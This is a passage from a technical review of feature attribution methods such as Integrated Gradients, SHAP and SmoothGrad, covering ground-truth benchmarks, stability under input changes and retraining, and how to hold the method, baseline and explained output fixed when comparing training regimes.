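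IG scored nearly perfectly on DiFull. This was expected because IG satisfies the dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for pixels that don't affect the output. The result is therefore little evidence of how well IG ranks the pixels that do affect it.

### XAI-Units: networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks themselves, so they know what each network computes. Each network has one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software engineering checks one piece of code. They derive the correct attributions for each network by setting features to a baseline, usually zero.

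In one test, a feature $c$ with value 0 or 1 switches off the effect of another feature $x$, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature reading uninformative. A small network with this behaviour is

$$f(x, c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 100c)$$

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 0. Lee and colleagues' rule first sets $c$ to zero, which raises the output to 2, so $c$ contributed −2. It then sets $x$ to zero, which lowers the output to 0, so $x$ contributed 2. IG instead uses the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, where $2x - 100c$ is negative everywhere except at the start. The gradient along the line is therefore zero, and IG attributes nothing to either feature.

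| | $x$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer if $c$ is removed first | 2 | −2 |
| Correct answer if $x$ is removed first | 0 | 0 |
| IG | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | −1 |

On the full version of this test, the mean squared error was 0.175 for IG and 0.055 for sampled Shapley values. But the table shows that IG would be exactly right if the rule removed $x$ first. In another unit test, $c$ changes the weight on $x$ instead of cancelling it, and the rule removes $x$ first. IG had no error there, and sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. Which method has the lower error therefore depends on the order of removal, which the network does not determine.

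The unit tests are more convincing when they expose faulty software. In one network, some features add the same amount to every logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities. But the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular attribution library, gave these features large attributions, with an average squared value of 62.9. That average fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the logits and applied the normalization that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend.

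### A known answer also assumes a baseline

The tabular benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) computes its correct attributions for linear data from $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the training mean. IG with any other baseline scores lower because it measures each feature's contribution relative to that baseline instead of the training mean.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a baseline when they extended the FunnyBirds approach to tables. They divided each feature's range into 100 steps and defined its true importance as the change in output when the feature moves down one step. On a measure of overlap with these true importances, where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.980 and IG with a zero baseline scored 0.642. Their rule still uses a baseline, the value one step below the input, although they list needing no external baseline as an advantage. Because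 that baseline is so close to the input, the rule measures something close to the slope, which is what the gradient computes. Where the output has saturated, the gradient is 0, which is correct under this rule, while IG's answer would be correct under a rule that sets the feature to zero.

### From constructed to natural data

A hand-built network can be harder to explain than a trained one. In the XAI-Units experiments, IG's error fell from 0.175 to 0.060 when Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the cancellation task, slightly below the 0.068 of sampled Shapley values. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients vanish. This result is a reason for caution about Yang and Kim's argument that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

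With trained networks, the correct answer is again uncertain. Lee and colleagues also trained image networks to recognise shapes on backgrounds that contained no information about the class. IG placed 95% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. Either IG works less well on the transformer or the transformer uses the background more, and we cannot tell which from the score.

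Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures in FunnyBirds and found little effect on their results, but they recommend also testing methods on natural images. Their ranking of methods differs between networks, with Grad-CAM scoring higher than IG on VGG16 but lower on ResNet-50.

### Do maps show what matters or what stands out?

Artificial cues often catch the eye, and an attribution method may find them for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent white watermark. They trained convolutional networks in three settings:

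- **Confounded:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it is on half of each.
- **No watermark:** it is absent during training.

The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar data but 0.79 on balanced data.

The researchers then computed maps for the same test images with and without the watermark, using IG, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.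 Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained on images without it.

A second study changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, half of the animals were darkened and half of the vehicles were lightened. In the balanced setting, a quarter of each class was darkened and a quarter lightened, and in a third setting the lightness was unchanged. For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel received a larger share of the attribution in brighter test images and a smaller share in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

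Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much a feature stands out. For IG, the baseline explains part of this, because they used the default black baseline and a white watermark moves pixels further from black. When they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, the watermark lowered IG's ratio in the confounded and balanced settings.

The study's standard is also whether the watermark was informative about the label, which is a fact about the data. A watermark can affect a network's output without being informative. Networks trained without the watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had it, so some attribution to the watermark was probably faithful. The study tested only one type of network for each task and did not include Grad-CAM.

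The result still matters when using a map to look for spurious cues, because a bright watermark appeared in the map whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. A suspected cue therefore needs a direct test, such as pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari image. The result also supports BAM's comparison of two models on the same images, because an object stands out equally for both models, so its prominence cannot by itself explain a difference between their maps.

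## Stability under small input changes and under retraining

BAM compares the maps of two models trained on different tasks. Differences between their maps are hard to interpret if maps differ almost as much between two nearly identical images, or between two runs of the same training procedure.

### Measuring stability for one model

To measure stability on the input side, a tester compares an input $x$ with slightly altered copies $x'$ that the model assigns to the same class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the first such measure in 2018. If $a(x)$ is the attribution for $x$, it is

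$$\max_{x'} \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A high value means that some small change in the input changes the attribution a lot. But a method whose numbers are ten times larger also scores ten times worse. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use percentage changes. Their relative input stability divides the percentage change in the attribution by the percentage change in the input. Relative output stability divides it by the change in the logits $h$ instead:

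$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big( \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon \big)}$$

The division in the numerator is done separately for each feature, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the names, high values mean low stability. A third version uses the change in a hidden layer's activations. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a network can give two similar inputs the same label while processing them quite differently, in which case their explanations should differ too. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists all three versions. In all three, a feature with almost no attribution can dominate the score, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a change of 900%.

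Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on tabular data on credit, bail and income, using 50 altered copies of each of 100 test points. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the versions of the stability measure that use activations or logits. However, stability alone doesn't make a method good, because a method that gave every input the same map would be perfectly stable.

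### Small changes can rearrange a map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so the random noise mostly reshuffled the rankings of nearby pixels.

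Deliberate changes to the images altered the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues changed each image in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to make the map less like the original, and kept the map that differed most while the predicted label stayed the same. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. IG was the most resistant of the three methods.

The cause is the curvature of the model's function. If a small change $\delta$ is added to the input, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. For the simplest curved model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, each entry of the gradient changes by the proportion

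$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

The most damaging change moves every feature by the same small amount in the direction of its weight's sign, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal, this sum is $\sqrt{d}$, so it is ten times as large for 10,000 features as for 100. This fits the finding that attribution maps for ImageNet photographs were easier to disturb than those for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

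In this model all entries of the gradient change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Rearranging a map requires several units with different weights. In a ReLU network, the function consists of flat pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet. The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has two such pieces:

| | Input (1, 0.99) | Input (0.99, 1) |
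|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| IG, baseline of zero | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

The gradient and IG reverse completely although the output does not change. For these two inputs, the ratio in the first formula is 100. SmoothGrad hardly changes because it averages the gradient over both pieces. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes another remedy, which replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the map. Making the curve gentler lowers the bound on how far the map can be manipulated, and doing so recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad worked about as well but took much more computation.

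Shapley values are stable here because they depend on outputs and not on slopes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive bounds for methods of this kind. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and removed features take fixed baseline values, then Shapley values satisfy

$$\lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert \le 2 \sqrt{d}\, L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

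In the example, the bound is 0.04 and the actual change is 0.014. For an image with 50,000 pixels, the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 447, so the guarantee is much weaker.

### When an unstable map is right

Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the attribution methods. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, so the map should change if the sensitivity is different at a nearby input. In the example, both gradients are correct, because a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the output at $(1, 0.99)$ but not at $(0.99, 1)$.

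IG is harder to defend here. It is supposed to explain the rise in the output from 0 to 1, and at both inputs either feature alone would have produced nearly all of that rise. The attributions reverse because IG's straight path to each input stays on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$. Shapley values describe the situation better, although IG satisfies its axioms at both inputs.

Variation caused by random sampling is more clearly a fault. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that common SHAP estimators can give different attributions for the same model and input because they draw different samples. Drawing more samples reduces this variation. Fixing the random seed makes the attributions repeatable, but they still depend on which seed was chosen.

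Too much stability can also be a fault. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) say that a map should stay the same under harmless changes but change when an adversarial example changes the network's decision. Guided backpropagation failed the second requirement on an image of a panda, where its map stayed almost the same after the network's prediction had switched to "busby". When similar inputs get different maps, a user can change the features whose attributions differ, in both inputs, and compare how the model's output responds. If the responses differ, at least part of the instability comes from the model.

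### Identical labels, unrelated gradients

Retraining can also make attributions unstable for a fixed input. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the converse, that models can behave differently and still have equal attributions.

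Take a classifier that answers "yes" where its score $h$ is positive and "no" where it is negative, and choose any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$. The proof builds a second classifier from $g$ in three steps:

1. In each "yes" region, add a constant to $g$ that makes it positive throughout.
2. In each "no" region, subtract a constant that makes it negative throughout.
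3. In a narrow strip along the decision boundary, multiply the result by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so that the score is continuous.

Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so the new score has the same gradient as $g$ outside the strip. The strip can be arbitrarily narrow.

For example, let both features lie between −1 and 1, let $h = x_1$ and choose $g = x_2$. Outside the strip, the new score is $x_2 + 1.1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 - 1.1$ where it is negative. Both classifiers output "yes" exactly when $x_1$ is positive. But at $(0.8, 0.5)$ the gradient of $h$ is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of the new score is $(0, 1)$, which is zero for $x_1$, the only feature that affects the label.

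Other methods can do better on this pair. IG gives the second classifier's features about 1.1 and 0.5 with the baseline $(0, 0)$, because the path from there to the input crosses the strip where $x_1$ matters. With the baseline $(0.3, 0)$, which is already in the "yes" region, it gives them 0 and 0.5.

The construction works because it fixes only the labels and lets the scores vary. Two models with the same score for every possible input would have the same gradients. Models with nearly equal scores can still have very different gradients, since adding $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. For Shapley values with baseline replacement, Lin and colleagues show that the attributions of two models differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest difference between their outputs. This largest difference is taken over inputs that include the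 unnatural ones created by removing features, so two models that agree on all real data can still get different Shapley values.

### How much retraining changes attributions in practice

A theorem about possible classifiers does not show which ones training produces, so Black and colleagues trained networks on seven datasets, 500 for each tabular dataset and 200 for each image dataset. In one series they varied only the random seed for the initial weights, and in the other they left a different single example out of each network's training set. They then compared the gradients of randomly chosen pairs of networks at the same test input. For reference, they also compared the gradients of one network at different inputs.

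The table gives the average fraction of the top five features that two attributions have in common. The last column comes from the series with different seeds.

| Dataset | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one example left out | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
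| Warfarin (drug dose) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds agreed on an average of 1.35 of the top five features. Some features had attributions with opposite signs in different networks. On the seizure data, attributions for the same recording in two networks were no more alike than attributions for different recordings in one network. These networks were about 98% accurate, so poor accuracy does not explain the instability.

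German Credit is also extreme in how often its networks disagreed about the label. Among 24 networks with different seeds, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test points, compared with 4% to 10% on the other datasets. Some difference in attributions is expected when predictions differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing only networks that predict the same class for the input. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data or the dropout of units. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced the lowest agreement between attributions. On images, agreement differed less between the three sources.

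### What ensembling repaired

Black and colleagues' remedy is a selective ensemble, in which several networks vote and the ensemble abstains if the vote is too close. In a two-class problem, at their 5% significance level, an ensemble of ten networks needs at least nine matching votes to make a prediction. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% probability under random guessing.

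With ten or more networks per ensemble, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels for any test point, but this required them to abstain on some points. Ensembles of 20 networks with different seeds abstained on 17% of German Credit cases and on 1% to 4% of cases in the other datasets.

The ensemble's attribution was the average of its members' gradients for the class that won the vote. Averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and letting the ensemble abstain improved it further on German Credit. The averaged map is more reproducible, but it does not explain any single member. Because differentiation is linear, the map is the gradient of the members' average score, whereas the ensemble's label comes from counting votes.

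### Different types of model

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether accurate models of different types give the same explanations when they agree on the label. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree model and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets and computed SHAP values for inputs on which all five agreed. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression.

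Linear and tree models can differ in which features they rank highest, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions. Its SHAP value for a feature is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, regardless of the other features' values. A tree model can make the effect of education depend on experience, and its SHAP value for education then reflects both features. On the Adult data, the highest-ranked features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a popular tree model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression.

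However, the comparison changes the SHAP estimator as well as the model. TreeSHAP computed exact values for the tree models, while KernelSHAP estimated values for logistic regression by sampling. Sampling noise was small, but the two estimators can also differ in how they treat absent features.

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model rather than to retraining, mainly because pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost by default uses all rows and columns for every tree, so a new seed probably produced the same model again. For neural networks, retraining alone can cause nearly as much disagreement as switching to another type of model. Between two neural networks of the same type, 34.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10.0% between tree models and 40% to 49% between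 models of different types. The study acknowledges the neural network result as a limitation of its account.

### Why correlated features have no stable ranking

Some instability under retraining is unavoidable if the data contain interchangeable features. Suppose a table lists income in both dollars and euros. One training run may produce a model that uses only the dollar column, and another may produce a model that uses only the euro column. The two models make identical predictions, but the attributions give all the credit to a different column in each.

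*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) turns this into a theorem about three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness axiom that IG satisfies. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than usual, because it refers only to agreement with the attributions, which may be wrong.

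The proof starts from two models, one in which the dollar column gets more credit and one in which the euro column does. A complete ranking must put one column above the other. A stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so it contradicts the attributions of one of them. The only assumption is that training can produce models that order the two features in opposite ways. This follows if the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. The proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

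Most of the evidence concerns tree models and overall feature importance rather than attributions for single inputs. In a survey of 77 datasets, 68% showed unstable feature rankings. For gradient-boosted trees, the theory predicts that the dominant feature of a correlated pair gets $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times the credit of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split. There is no general formula for neural networks, and the result applies to them only if training makes one feature of a group dominant.

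The proposed solution is to give up completeness. Averaging SHAP importances over many models leaves interchangeable features roughly tied, which accurately describes the data. If the importances of two features differ by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models, the recommended number of models is $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. For example, if $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, this gives 25 models. If the noise is normally distributed, averaging over the recommended number of models ranks the two features correctly about 95% of the time.

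### Estimating retraining noise

Retraining noise is the difference in attributions between models that differ only in their random seed or in a trivial change to the training data. It is the baseline for comparing two training regimes, because a difference that also appears between two models trained under the same regime with different seeds is not evidence that the regime affects attributions.

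To estimate it, a researcher trains $K$ models with different seeds under each of the regimes $A$ and $B$ and computes attributions for the same inputs with the same method and baseline. If $a_i^A$ is the attribution for seed $i$ under regime $A$, the noise within that regime and the difference between the regimes are

$$W_A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert a_i^A - a_j^A \rVert^2, \qquad D_{AB} = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i,j} \lVert a_i^A - a_j^B \rVert^2$$

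The effect of the regime, without the noise, is

$$D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(W_A + W_B)$$

On average, this estimate equals the squared distance between the two regimes' mean attributions. For example, if $W_A$ is 9, $W_B$ is 7 and $D_{AB}$ is 10, only 2 of the 10 come from the change of regime. Comparing one model from each regime would have attributed all 10 to that change. The estimate can be slightly negative when the regime has no effect. If the method uses random sampling, repeated runs on one fixed model show how much of $W_A$ is sampling noise.

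Three seeds per regime are too few to reach significance at the conventional 5% level. The pairs of models are not independent, because each model appears in several of them, so the test has to reassign whole models between the regimes at random. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes 10% the lowest possible p-value. The minimum falls to 2.9% with four seeds per regime, which allow 35 splits, and to 0.8% with five.

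The noise also depends on the level of detail. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares rankings of image regions instead of single pixels, and most of its results were highly stable across seeds for two image networks. Comparing regions may therefore be enough to tell whether a model relies on an object or its background.

Averaging over seeds cannot remove a bias that the attribution method adds to every model's attributions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) separates this bias from seed variation by fine-tuning ten text models with different seeds and pooling their attributions for each method. The pooled attributions still favoured different words and positions depending on the method.

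## Why the method and baseline must stay fixed when training regimes are compared

An attribution depends on the model, the input, the method and the baseline. To find out how a change of training regime affected the model, a researcher has to keep the other three the same. Training several models per regime lets the researcher account for retraining noise, but not for differences caused by using different methods or baselines.

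### Separating the model effect from the baseline effect

Suppose regime A produces the model $f_A = 2x_1 + x_2$ and regime B produces $f_B = x_1 + 2x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 2 and 1 in model A, and 1 and 2 in model B. Model B relies more on $x_2$, which matches its weights.

Now suppose the researcher uses the baseline $(0, 0.9)$ for model B only. The second feature then changes by just 0.1 between baseline and input, so B's attributions are 1 and 0.2. B now appears to rely less on $x_2$ than A does, although it actually relies on it more.

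The attribution of $x_2$ appears to have changed by $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. If $a(f, x')$ is the attribution of $x_2$ for model $f$ with baseline $x'$, this change has two parts:

$$a(f_B, x'_B) - a(f_A, x'_A) = \underbrace{a(f_B, x'_A) - a(f_A, x'_A)}_{\text{model effect: } 2 - 1 = +1} + \underbrace{a(f_B, x'_B) - a(f_B, x'_A)}_{\text{baseline effect: } 0.2 - 2 = -1.8}$$

A researcher who has computed only the values 1 and 0.2 cannot separate the two effects, because that takes B's attribution from A's baseline. The full set of four combinations is:

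| Baseline | Model A | Model B | Difference for $x_2$ (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | +1 |
| (0, 0.9) | 2 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.2 | +0.1 |

Comparing A and B within either row leads to the right conclusion. The error comes from taking A from the top row and B from the bottom one. But the size of the model effect still depends on the shared baseline. In a linear model, the difference for feature $i$ is $(w_i^B - w_i^A)(x_i - x'_i)$, which changes sign when the baseline value moves from below the input value to above it. With the baseline $(0, 2)$, $x_2$ gets −1 in A and −2 in B. The more negative attribution here means that B relies on the feature more, so the researcher has to know whether the input is above or below the baseline.

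Changing the base method causes the same problem. Suppose both regimes produce the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, but IG with a baseline of 0 gives 1. Using the gradient for one regime and IG for the other would therefore show a difference between identical models.

Smoothing can also create an apparent difference between regimes. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 0.99)$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, while SmoothGrad gave 0.53 and 0.47. If a researcher smoothed only one regime's maps, the model trained under that regime would seem to have learned to use both features. Smoothing can also resemble a change of baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that expected gradients with noisy copies of the input as baselines is very similar to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input.

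### What else to hold fixed

The explained output should be the same quantity for every model, usually a logit. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) applies IG to the logit because the sigmoid, the two-class version of the softmax, saturates. The gradient of a probability $P$ is $P(1 - P)$ times the gradient of the logit. This factor is 0.105 for a logit of 2 and 0.0066 for a logit of 5, so if two models have these logits and the same logit gradients, the more confident one has probability gradients 16 times smaller. If probabilities were explained, a regime that only made the model more confident would seem to make it less sensitive to every feature.

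Logits have a different weakness, which is that two models can have identical probabilities for every input and still have different logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, one model may have the logits $3x_1$ and $0$, and another $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the attributions of the first logit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 0 in the first model and 3 and 1 in the second. Explaining the difference between the two logits gives 3 and 0 in both models. With more than two classes, the researcher can explain the logit of interest minus the average of all the logits.

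Every model also needs enough integration steps. Martino and Tschiatschek warn in *FRInGe* (2026) that the numerical error can be large when gradients vary sharply along the path, so the number of steps needed can differ between models. A researcher should find how many steps are enough for the model that needs the most, and use that number for all of them.

How signs are handled matters because taking absolute values before averaging makes noise look like importance. If an unused feature's attribution is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average is 0 but its average absolute value is about $0.8\sigma$. A regime that produces noisier gradients would then seem to make the model use every feature more. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of models that detect depression from brain recordings,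 takes absolute values before averaging over time, subjects and folds (repeated splits of the data). A comparison of regimes should also report the signed averages.

Attributions often need rescaling before models are compared, because one model's outputs and attributions may be larger than another's. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a regime that can make a model less sensitive to protected features such as age. To check this, the researchers compared the IG attributions of models trained this way with those of conventionally trained models. IG attributions have no fixed range, so the researchers rescaled them, using a range of 0 to 1 for the real-world datasets.

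Suppose age, income and debt get attributions of 2, 4 and 0 in one model and 2, 10 and 0 in another. After rescaling, the value for age falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although its original attribution is the same in both models. Rescaling suited the study, which examined how important protected features were relative to the others, but the rescaled values alone cannot show that age contributes less in the second model.

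Rescaling attributions to the range 0 to 1 also moves the zero point if some are negative. Attributions of −4, 0 and 4 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a feature that contributed nothing gets 0.5. For datasets with two features, the study instead divided absolute attributions by the difference between the largest and smallest attribution. This inflates both values when they are close. For example, 2 and 1 stay the same, but 2 and 1.9 become 20 and 19. Dividing each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions avoids both problems and keeps the signs.

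Drawing a heatmap also involves rescaling the attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps them at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colours. If each map has its own colour scale, a model with attributions ten times larger can produce the same map, so maps shown side by side need a common scale or a note that only their patterns are comparable.

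The test inputs should also be the same for every model. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the network's intermediate feature maps. They explained the logit of the predicted class, used a zero baseline for every network, and averaged their measures over 1,000 random test images that all three networks classified correctly. If each network were tested on its own set of correctly classified images, the least accurate network would probably have the easiest ones. Because all three networks classified the shared images correctly, they also predicted the same class for each image, so the explained output was the same.

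This selection excludes at least a third of the test images in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because the three networks were 96.3%, 70.8% and 66.6% accurate. The excluded images include those on which the networks disagree, and the networks may differ most in how they use their inputs on these images. A second comparison on all test images, with the logit of the true class as the explained output, would show whether the selection affects the results.

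Bhusal and colleagues also kept the training settings identical, so that differences between the maps come from the regime rather than the learning rate or the length of training. Unlike smoothing applied to finished maps, the blurring block is part of a regime, but it also changes the architecture. Comparing the two adversarially trained networks isolates the effect of the block, while comparing the network that has the block with the ordinary one mixes that effect with the effect of adversarial training.

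### The same baseline can mean different things to different models

Two models can have different outputs at the same baseline. Cui and Fan show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) that DETR, a network that locates objects in photographs, outputs boxes and class scores even for a black image. Suppose two models both have a logit of 6 for a photograph, but for a black image one has a logit of 0 and the other a logit of 2. Their attributions then sum to 6 and 4. The second model's total is lower because black already counts as some evidence for the class in that model. Researchers should therefore report each model's output at the baseline along with its attributions.

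Models can be trained to be neutral at a shared baseline. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) uses a molecule whose features are all zero as the baseline. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules and 66 copies of the baseline, with half the copies labeled 1 and half labeled 0. The best prediction for such contradictory labels is 0.5, and the networks learned to make it. A comparison of training regimes would need to add these baseline examples to every regime, and the results would then apply to models trained with them. This approach also can't be used to compare finished models, because it requires training.

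A baseline can also resemble the training data of one model but not another. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. A standard ResNet-50's predictions quickly changed, even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A network trained with half of the patches missing was much less affected.

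If a researcher compared these two regimes with a black baseline, part of the difference in attributions could come from how each network responds to black rather than how it uses ordinary photographs. The evidence for this is indirect for IG, which darkens the whole image evenly instead of removing patches, and more direct for LIME, which removes regions. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations of the standard network with eight baseline colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed barely more between colours than random rankings would.

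A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out entirely. Jain and colleagues mainly compare a ResNet with blackened patches to a transformer with omitted patches. This comparison needs an additional control because both the architecture and the method of removal change. They also tested the transformer with blackened pixels, which helps separate the two effects.

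A shared baseline can also hide a difference between regimes. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin lesions because melanomas are dark and would get almost no attribution under any regime. With that baseline, finding no difference between regimes in the lesion's attribution would be weak evidence that the models treat the lesion alike.

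### When zero is a different image for each model

A baseline of zeros may represent different inputs for models trained under different regimes. If one regime scales pixels from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, an array of zeros is black for the first model and mid-grey for the second.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed the consequences with two networks that differ only in such an encoding. In a one-feature version, the original model is $f_1(x) = 2x$. The second model receives the shifted input $z = x + 1$ and computes $f_2(z) = 2z - 2$, so the two always give the same output. At $x = 1$, both output 2. But with a baseline of zero, IG gives 2 for $f_1$ and 4 for $f_2$, because $z = 0$ corresponds to $x = -1$, where the output is $-2$. With the baseline $z = 1$, which matches $x = 0$, IG gives 2 for both models.

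They tested the same idea on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The networks differed only in their first-layer biases, which cancelled the shift, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps were identical. Their IG maps differed when both used a baseline of zero, but agreed when each used the darkest value in its dataset. SmoothGrad maps agreed whenever the maps of the underlying method did, and differed otherwise, so smoothing all the maps in the same way does not correct a mismatched baseline.

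Using the darkest value as the baseline works only if the shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to all the images, the maps differed again, because a uniformly dark baseline did not contain the pattern. They could also choose the shift so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the map for a digit.

They concluded that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison is unfair because it shifts the images but not the zero baseline. When Tan shifted both together, the original explanation returned.

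This follows from the formula. If $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2,\; x + m,\; x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}(f_1,\; x,\; x')$$

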